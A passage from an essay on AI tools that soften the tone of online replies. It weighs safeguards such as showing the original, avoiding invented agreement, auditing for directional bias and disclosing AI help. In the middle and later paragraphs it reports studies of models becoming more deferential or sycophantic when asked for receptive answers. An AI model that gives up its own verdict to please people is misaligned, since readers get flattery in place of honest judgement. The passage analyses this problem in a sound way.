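| Keep factual claims as strong as they were | False claims become harder to challenge | The disagreement remains blunt |
| Audit for directional bias | The tool favours one side | Audits are expensive and need a definition of neutrality |
| Disclose the model's help | Readers give credit that the writer hasn't earned | Sincere writers lose credit too |

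Showing the writer the original next to the suggestion, with the changes highlighted, has almost no downside. But if the addressee could also see the original with one click, they would probably read the insult. A site could compromise by storing the original and releasing it only if the writer and addressee disagreed about what had been said. That would protect the addressee from the insult, but the site would have to keep hostile drafts that their writers had chosen not to send.

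The rule against invented agreement would exclude some of the most effective wording. Kambhatla and colleagues consider it a flaw in their "agreement" strategy that GPT-4 often merely acknowledged the comment. They suggest that a more distinct version might use "yes, but" even where there is nothing to agree on. On grounds of sincerity, acknowledging the comment is better than inventing agreement. A stricter tool could also replace "I understand", which only the writer can know to be true, with a restatement that the addressee can check, such as "You think we need to act on climate change." Alternatively, the tool could ask the writer, "Is there anything here you agree with?" and use only the answer. This would take longer, and many people would presumably skip the question.

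When a model forms its own judgement, the same concern is a reason to have it settle that judgement before changing the tone. In tests by Isley and colleagues, this worked for Gemini 3.7 Flash as well as for Claude. Gemini's deference score rose from 0.49 to 0.54 when it was asked directly for more receptive answers, but only to 0.50 when it answered first and then reworded the answer. The extra step makes each answer slower and more expensive to produce.

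Auditors need to choose their measures carefully. Isley and colleagues found that common tests for "social sycophancy", which look for signs such as validation and indirect language, gave receptive rewrites higher sycophancy scores even though almost all the rewrites kept the original verdict. A company that relied on such a test might reject faithful rewrites and approve blunt ones. An audit for directional bias would avoid this mistake, but the company would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the model or the instructions. The company would also have to decide what equal treatment means. If one side's original replies are more hostile, a tool that makes every reply equally gentle will change that side's words more.

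Disclosure can take several forms. A label on each rewritten reply gives readers the most information, but it may discourage considerate people from using the tool, while people who want to deceive can paste in unlabelled chatbot text. A site could instead tell everyone that writers have access to rewriting help. This would spare writers the stigma of a label, but readers might doubt every considerate reply, including those written without help. A site could also let writers state what the model did, for instance "AI helped me with the tone; the argument is mine". This tells readers more than a general label, but it relies on writers to notice what the model changed.
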